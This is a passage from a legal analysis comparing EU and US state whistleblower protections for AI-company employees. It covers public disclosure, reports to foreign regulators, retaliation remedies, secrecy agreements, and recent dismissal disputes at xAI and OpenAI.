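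A worker who waits for an authority to fail to act before going public must wait at least three months, and it is less clear how this rule applies to reports made through the AI Office's tool. The time limit in Article 15 is the one for national authorities, so if the AI Office did nothing for three months, an employer could argue that the limit had never started to run. A court would probably reject this argument, since Article 6(4) treats reports to EU bodies like other external reports. A worker could remove the doubt by sending a copy of the report to her national authority at the start.

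The American laws give much less protection to public disclosure. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect it even when danger is imminent. Neither section 1102.5 nor section 740 includes the press among the permitted recipients of a report. Federal labour law protects most employees who join together to tell the press about their own working conditions, but a warning about a dangerous model mainly concerns other people's safety.

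Illinois is one of two states whose law leaves more room for argument. The clause on AI violations that will be added to its Whistleblower Act in January doesn't specify who must receive a report, although the older clauses do. An employee who reported a violation to a newspaper could argue that the legislature left the recipient open on purpose. Her employer would answer that lawmakers are unlikely to have made such a large change without stating it.

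Connecticut's section 31-51q protects employees' speech about matters of public concern if it does not substantially interfere with their work or working relationships. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), the state's Supreme Court held that this can include speech in the course of an employee's duties if it concerns serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. Although Connecticut has the thinnest of the frontier laws, this statute perhaps makes it the best of the four states for a worker who has already spoken to a reporter. Relying on the statute is still risky, because she would learn how a court viewed her case only after losing her job.

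Under Section 740, testifying at a public hearing can partly substitute for going to the press. The law protects an employee who testifies before a public body holding a hearing into her employer's practices, and she does not have to notify the employer first. On 5 October 2026, recently departed employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind testified at a public hearing of the New York City Council about what they called a reckless culture. Section 740 would protect a current employee in New York who did the same, but only if the hearing concerned a practice of her own company that she reasonably believed to be illegal or a specific danger. The Associated Press reports that one witness, the former Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon, told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. The law would probably not protect a current employee for such a general forecast.

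### Should the law protect leaks to the press?

The best evidence for allowing public disclosure comes from OpenAI, which backed down over its exit agreements within a week of the first press report. It remains unclear whether the SEC ever acted on the complaint about those agreements. Publicity also works where an authority has no power to act, as may be true of California's attorney general when a danger breaks no law. The European Union accepted part of this reasoning in the Directive, whose second recital describes both reports and public disclosures as part of enforcement.

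The exit agreements were an easy case, though, because publishing a contract endangers nobody. A researcher who wants to prove that a model gives instructions for a nerve agent may be tempted to publish the prompt that produces them, which would spread the danger she is warning about. A regulator can check the claim in private. If a newspaper gets the story wrong, the company may be unable to correct it without revealing more than it should. Companies might also respond to a broad right to publish by showing test results to fewer people, leaving fewer employees able to notice a problem.

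These objections are better reasons to put conditions on public disclosure than to ban it completely. Article 15's order of steps is close to what the 2024 open letter's signatories asked for, which was protection for people who publish after other processes have failed. Its main weakness for AI is the three-month wait, which the exception for imminent danger partly fixes. California could adopt a similar rule with a shorter wait and protect only disclosures about the existence and nature of a danger, excluding details that would help someone exploit it.

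| Law | Outside bodies that may receive a report | Must the employer hear first? | Disclosure to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Directive | National authorities; EU bodies, including the AI Office | No | Protected on conditions |
| SB 53 (California) | The state attorney general; federal authorities | No | No explicit protection |
| Section 1102.5 (California) | Government and law enforcement agencies | No | No explicit protection |
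| Section 31-51m (Connecticut) | State and federal agencies | No | Not under this section; perhaps under section 31-51q |
| Whistleblower Act (Illinois) | Government agencies | No | Arguable from 2027, for violations of the AI law |
| Section 740 (New York) | Any public body, including individual legislators | Yes, with five exceptions | None, except through testimony at a hearing |

### A report from San Francisco to Brussels

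Most frontier models come from California, and their developers sell them in Europe. An employee in San Francisco may therefore be the first to learn that her company has breached the AI Act, for example by failing to evaluate a model with systemic risk that Europeans already use. The AI Office will accept her report. AIWI confirms that people outside the EU can use the office's reporting tool, and suggests that they might want to because the tool is confidential and the office has technical expertise and the power to enforce the rules.

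European law probably won't protect a San Francisco employee if her employer finds out about her report. She could argue that the Directive covers her, because it doesn't require people who report to live in the EU or hold an EU nationality, and its list of protected people is open-ended. But the Directive works through national statutes, so she would have to persuade a court in Ireland or France that its country's statute governs a dismissal in San Francisco. Under the EU's conflict-of-laws rules, the protections that apply to an employment contract are normally those of the country where the employee habitually works, which in her case points to California law.

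AIWI describes the test slightly differently, saying that EU protection is for people whose contracts fall under EU law. That is a good rule of thumb for the researcher in San Francisco but too narrow for some other workers. If she moved permanently to Lisbon and worked remotely under a contract that chose California law, the contract could not take away the mandatory protections of Portuguese law. A two-month secondment to Lisbon probably wouldn't be enough, because a temporary posting does not change where someone habitually works.

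The California legislature did not write its law with foreign regulators in mind. SB 53 doesn't protect a report to the European Commission, even from a covered employee about a catastrophic danger, because the Commission is neither the attorney general nor a federal authority. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of state or federal statutes and of local, state or federal regulations, so it doesn't cover breaches of the AI Act. Neither US nor EU law is likely to protect a California employee who reports only a breach of the AI Act, and only to the Commission.

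Her position improves if the same facts also break an American law. A missing evaluation may violate a promise in the framework that SB 53 requires her company to follow. She could then say she disclosed a violation of state law to "a government or law enforcement agency", as section 1102.5 requires. It is unsettled whether an EU agency counts. The section doesn't limit the phrase to American agencies, but the laws it refers to are all American, and her employer would argue that the agencies must be American too.

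The safest course is to tell California's attorney general about the state violation before she writes to Brussels, or on the same day. That gives her one clearly protected report. Her employer could still claim that it dismissed her for sending confidential documents to a foreign authority, not for her report to the attorney general. A court would then have to decide which report led to the dismissal.

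She may have a third option, which is to report to the SEC. AIWI says that American insiders can sometimes gain protection through the SEC's whistleblower programme if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders. It adds that reporting to the AI Office does not automatically forfeit that protection. If the company had assured investors that it complied with the AI Act, evidence of a serious breach might qualify. The SEC has its own procedure, and she should take legal advice before starting it.

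American regulators likewise accept tips from overseas but have limited power to protect the people who send them, as Karl Koch of AIWI observed in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. By AIWI's count, a fifth of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States. But in *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court in New York held that the SEC programme's anti-retaliation rule did not cover a Taiwanese compliance officer who said Siemens's Chinese business had dismissed him for reporting suspected corruption.

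A colleague at the company's Dublin subsidiary may be better placed to write to the AI Office. If she learned of the breach through her own work, Irish law protects her report, even though the breach happened at the American parent. The researcher in San Francisco would still be at risk if anyone worked out who had told her.

The Directive covers reports to national authorities in the EU and to EU bodies. If the Dublin colleague wrote to California's attorney general because the company had misled the public there, her report would fall outside the Directive's external channels, and she would need to find protection in some broader rule of Irish law.

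## Do the remedies deter retaliation and defeat secrecy agreements?

A researcher who reports a problem the law covers to the proper authority can still lose her job. Whether the law then helps her depends on who has to prove why she lost it, and on whether the amount the company could have to pay is large enough to matter to a large AI developer.

### A dismissal six weeks after a report

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a safety researcher at a large developer reports to a public authority that her company skipped a required weapons evaluation, and that the model, which is about to go on sale, could help a novice make a nerve agent. On 15 March the company dismisses her, saying that she mishandled confidential files and that her report played no part in the decision. The table assumes that the law protected her report and, for New York, that she told her supervisor first.

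| Law | Where she takes her claim | Who must prove the reason for the dismissal | What she can recover | Penalty on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and section 1102.5 (California) | State court or the Labor Commissioner | She shows that the report contributed; the company must then prove it would have dismissed her anyway | Damages, legal fees, an early injunction | Up to $10,000 |
| Section 740 (New York) | State court, within two years | Mainly the researcher | Reinstatement or front pay, lost pay, legal fees, punitive damages | Up to $10,000 |
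| Whistleblower Act (Illinois) | State court | She shows a link; the company can defend itself by proving solely other grounds | Reinstatement, lost pay, up to $10,000 in extra damages, legal fees | $10,000 |
| SB 5 (Connecticut) | The attorney general sues; her own right to sue is doubtful | Not specified | Whatever a court orders at the attorney general's request | Up to $1,000 per violation |
| The Directive, in Ireland | Workplace Relations Commission | The company | Up to five years' pay | Up to €250,000 on conviction |

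California's test is the most favourable to her of the American tests. Section 1107.1, in FindLaw's text, requires her to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. An email in which her manager complained about the report might be enough. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had not reported. Records showing that it dismissed other employees for handling files the same way would help its case.

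The same test governs claims under section 1102.5, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). The timing also helps her, because section 98.6 of the Labor Code presumes retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a protected activity, including a report made under section 1102.5. But section 98.6 refers only to the chapter that contains section 1102.5, and SB 53 added a separate chapter, so the presumption may not extend to a report of a danger that breaks no law. She should therefore base her claim on the skipped evaluation as well as on the nerve agent.

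A lawsuit can take years, so SB 53 lets a whistleblower ask for a temporary order at once. Ordinarily, someone seeking an injunction has to show that money could not repair the harm later, which is hard to do with lost wages. Under SB 53, the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company violated the section, and it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The company can't suspend the order by appealing. However, the order would not stop the company from dismissing her for unrelated conduct, and the company might comply by paying her to stay at home.

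The fines are much weaker. LawAI points out that the penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, while the cap for other violations of SB 53 is $1 million. A large developer could therefore be fined a hundred times more for publishing a misleading framework than for dismissing the researcher who exposed it. The $10,000 penalty may not apply if she reported only a danger that broke no law, because the clause LawAI cites is in section 1102.5 and refers to violations of that section.

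New York gives a whistleblower two years to sue and the right to a jury trial. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists front pay (compensation for future earnings, in place of reinstatement), a $10,000 civil penalty and punitive damages among the remedies the state added in 2022. Punitive damages are available only if the violation was wilful, malicious or wanton. They have no fixed cap, but the US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will rarely survive review.

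Retaliation is harder to prove in New York because Section 740 does not shift the burden of proof to the employer as California law does. Courts usually borrow the test from discrimination cases, in which the employee has to show that the company's stated reason is a pretext. If she did mishandle a file, a New York jury could more easily accept that as the reason.

If a whistleblower's contract sends employment disputes to arbitration, the Federal Arbitration Act usually lets the employer move the claim to a private arbitrator instead of a jury, in both California and New York. The company then avoids a public trial, which may worry it more than the damages.

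In Illinois, a company has a defence only if it acted *solely* on grounds unrelated to the report, so showing mixed motives isn't enough. The attorney general can also sue.

Enforcement of Connecticut's frontier section depends on the state's attorney general, which Davis Polk contrasts with California's private right of action. Davis Polk also notes that an appeal does not suspend an injunction the attorney general wins. An injunction could matter much more than a $1,000 fine, but the researcher can't make him seek one. She could sue under section 31-51m for reinstatement, back pay and legal fees, but only if her disclosure concerned a violation of law. She would normally have to sue within 90 days, which gives her until the middle of June.

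If she reports a danger that breaks no law, her best chance in Connecticut may be a claim for wrongful discharge. Since *Sheets v. Teddy's Frosted Foods* (1980), the state's courts have let employees sue over some dismissals that violate public policy. She could argue that the frontier section states such a policy. Connecticut courts usually reject these claims where a statute already gives the worker a remedy, so her argument is stronger if CBIA is right that the section allows no private lawsuit.

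### The European presumption

A worker in Dublin has much less to prove than one in San Francisco. Under Article 21 of the Directive, he has to establish only that he made a protected report and then suffered a detriment, not that one caused the other. The court must presume retaliation, and the company has to prove that it acted on duly justified grounds. But the Directive does not require the company to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, so a well-documented reason might succeed in Dublin and fail in San Francisco.

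Article 19 lists many forms of retaliation, including dismissal, threats, bad performance reviews, blacklisting and the early termination of a supplier's contract. Article 20 requires member states to provide whistleblowers with free, independent advice, and with legal aid in criminal and cross-border civil cases. Article 22 protects the managers a whistleblower accuses. They keep the presumption of innocence and the right to be heard, and the authorities must protect their identities during the investigation.

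Article 21 also requires interim relief and full compensation, under rules each country sets. In Ireland he could ask the Circuit Court to order the company to keep paying him until the case ends, but he normally has to apply within 21 days, by 5 April. Ireland caps compensation at five years' pay. That is generous for most workers, but if a researcher's unvested shares are worth more, it may fall short of the full compensation the Directive requires.

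Article 23 requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for retaliation, obstruction, vexatious lawsuits, revealing a reporter's identity and knowingly false reports, but it sets no amounts. Germany's maximum fine for retaliation is €50,000, which can rise to €500,000 for a company. In Ireland retaliation is a crime, and a manager can go to prison for up to two years. The threat of prison probably deters managers more than a fine that the company pays.

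### What a secrecy agreement can still forbid

Companies can discourage reports without dismissing anyone, as OpenAI did with its 2024 exit agreements. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make, adopt, enforce or enter into a contract that prevents covered employees from making reports the law protects. Because the ban covers enforcement, it also applies to agreements that staff signed before 2026. Another clause bars them from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting violations under section 1102.5.

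These bans protect only reports to the recipients named in the statutes. A promise never to criticise the company in public could therefore still be enforceable, as long as it left the employee free to contact the attorney general. The exit agreements would have been partly unlawful, but SB 53 would not have allowed the people who signed them to speak to the press.

The Directive goes further. Under Article 21, a person who makes a protected report or public disclosure does not break any restriction on disclosing information if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. She can use this as a defence if the company sues her for defamation, breach of secrecy or disclosure of trade secrets. Article 24 adds that no agreement or policy can waive her rights, including an agreement to arbitrate.

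The word "necessary" limits what she can hand over. A researcher who reports a missing evaluation could send the test plan and the launch schedule, but would struggle to justify sending the model's training code. SB 53 has no necessity test, although a court might still ask whether unrelated files were part of her report. Under the Directive, she is also not liable for copying files unless she committed a separate crime in getting them, such as hacking. SB 53 does not address how she obtained the files, so the employer in the example could still argue that it dismissed her for mishandling them.

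New York's section 740 has no express rule on secrecy agreements. An employee could argue that suing her for breach of contract is retaliation, or that a court should not enforce a contract that hides danger from the authorities. Both arguments are reasonable, but she would have to sign or break the agreement before learning whether a judge agreed.

A federal law fills part of the gap in all four states. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people, including contractors, immunity under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act refers to federal, state and local officials, so it probably doesn't cover a report to the AI Office. It probably also doesn't cover a report of a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 was written for such dangers, so it protects California's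 safety staff better when they report one. In New York, section 740 protects a worker who reports such a danger from dismissal, but the worker has no express defense to a trade secrets claim.

### The first disputes

No AI worker appears to have brought a claim under SB 53's whistleblower rules, or a claim concerning a breach of the AI Act under a national law that implements the Directive. The closest case is Devin Kim's. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed in Santa Clara County in June, alleges wrongful termination and violations of sections 1102.5 and 98.6 and of California's unfair competition law. Kim could not rely on SB 53 because xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before the law took effect.

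Kim alleges that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba dismissed him just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. The companies did not immediately comment, and the allegations are unproven. The complaint says Kim warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He has to tie his warnings to unlawful acts because section 1102.5 protects reports of violations, and xAI may well argue that predicting future violations doesn't count as reporting a violation.

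Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports a more specific accusation, that Ba misrepresented metrics to avoid an audit required by EU rules. That sounds more like a legal violation, but section 1102.5 probably does not cover EU rules. Kim is seeking compensatory and punitive damages. Under SB 53, he could have relied on the danger itself if he had shown that his job leading research tooling made him a covered employee.

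The dispute most like the worked example began on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* says the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones. The three said they had raised concerns internally about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had allegedly mishandled.

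OpenAI denied any retaliation. It said the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Korbak gave a different account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), saying the company had told him verbally that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

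There is no public sign that the three have filed a claim. If they worked in California and filed one, their contacts with METR would probably not help them, because METR is neither a public authority nor a person with authority inside OpenAI. Their internal warnings might help, if they could show that these were protected reports and contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them for the leak anyway. OpenAI could win with good records of a serious leak, but the lack of a written explanation makes it harder to tell whether it has such records.

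*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes another dismissal at OpenAI, of a senior safety executive in January. In the weeks before, she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The paper argues that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. That is somewhat too pessimistic about California, where an employee need only prove that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. But the executive would first have to show that she had reported a violation of law or a catastrophic danger, and an objection to a risky product often reports neither.

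### Are the sums large enough?

The fines are plainly too small to deter large developers. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer under SB 53, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. LawAI doubts that a $10,000 fine would deter any large developer, but adds that a lawsuit by the employee might. Damages could include shares worth far more than the employee's salary. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

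A company may be willing to pay even several million dollars to remove a persistent critic. According to recital 95 of the Directive, if employers can choose, larger organisations may systematically pay compensation instead of reinstating workers, which would discourage future whistleblowers. An order to reinstate the researcher, or a public trial of the company's safety record, would be harder to treat as a business expense.

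Research from other industries suggests that retaliation is common and that money affects who speaks up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee alleged dismissal, forced resignation or a significant change in duties. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation may be more likely to be named, so the true rate is probably lower. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints when states made unemployment benefits more generous. If AI workers respond similarly, an early order that keeps their salary coming in may encourage more reports than a large award five years later.

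Rewards seem to have a stronger effect. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. But losses from fraud against a public insurer are easier to estimate than those from a catastrophe that has not happened, and none of the laws compared here offers a reward. A reward would not necessarily be large, either. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the sanctions it collects. The same share of SB 53's maximum fine would be at most $300,000, which many frontier researchers earn in less than a year. The AI Act's fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a European reward could be large enough to be worth the risk.

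### The federal bill

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give workers in every state a federal claim. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the Act would protect reports of a security vulnerability, a violation of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. It sets no casualty threshold. The product engineer and the contract red-teamer could both use it, whereas California leaves them unprotected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

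The bill as introduced also has stronger remedies than most of the state laws. A worker would complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. She could win reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees, and an arbitration agreement could not keep her out of court. Legal 500 gives the time limit as six years and notes that the bill offers no reward, although a worker who exposes fraud against the federal government may be able to earn one under the False Claims Act. Workers could report to members of Congress, among others.

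It is weakest when a company has broken only state law. If a company broke a promise in the framework that SB 53 requires, but no federal rule or specific danger was involved, the worker would still have to rely on state law for protection.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. A single senator can block that procedure, and the bill was still pending in early November. Wider negotiations were also in trouble. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the election. Democrats then won both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unless Congress passes Grassley's bill before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Grassley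 will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee. The bill has supporters in both parties, so it could still pass under the new majority.

### If Congress overrides the state laws

Other proposals could take protection away. The executive order of December 2025 can't repeal a state law by itself, although besides lawsuits it threatens states with the loss of federal funds, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe. An act of Congress could do much more, and several versions are in circulation:

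- A House draft from June 2026 would override state laws on how companies build models for three years, while sparing general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights statutes. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that under the package the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that a companion bill, the FRONTIER Act, contains federal duties to publish safety information and report incidents.
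- Representative Lori Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only *less* stringent state laws. Lau and colleagues add that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.
- Anthropic circulated a draft that would bar states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says this would kill most of the three states' frontier laws. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the language on state powers.

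Suppose Congress cancelled California's transparency duties without replacing them. SB 53 protects a safety researcher who reports that her company "has violated" the chapter containing those duties. She could argue that the words remain on the books and that Congress removed only the state's power over AI models, leaving its power to stop employers from punishing staff. The company would answer that nobody can violate a duty that has no legal force, and it would probably win, at least for reports made after the change. Section 1102.5 would not help her, because it also requires a violation. A researcher who reported before the change would have a better case, since she had reasonable cause at the time to believe there was a violation.

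A worker's right to report a catastrophic danger does not depend on SB 53's transparency duties, and the act's labour provisions have their own definition of catastrophic risk. If Congress overrode the transparency duties, the right would survive unless Congress also overrode the labour provisions. A developer might argue that the labour provisions are not general law, since they bind only frontier developers. The better view is that a ban on retaliation does not govern how anyone builds a model, but Congress could easily settle the question by statute.

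If Congress replaced the state duties with federal ones, little would change for staff outside safety roles. Section 1102.5 protects reports of federal violations, so it would cover a product engineer in San Francisco who reported a breach of the new federal law. Safety staff would lose more, because SB 53's protection for reporting violations, and the right to report them through the anonymous internal channel, apply only to violations of the state's chapter. For reports of federal violations, they would have to rely on section 1102.5, which has an exception for trade secrets.

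In New York and Illinois, a worker could no longer report a breach of a state framework as such, but could still report a specific danger under the general whistleblower statute. Connecticut would lose no transparency duties because it has none.

California would still protect some reports about safety claims whatever happened to SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident, alleging that its safety promises were deceptive and that its conduct was a public nuisance. He wants the company to give up the profits from its allegedly risky practices, which could far exceed any fine under SB 53. Laws against deceiving customers apply to every industry, and the June draft would leave them in place, so section 1102.5 would still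 protect an employee who reported a violation.
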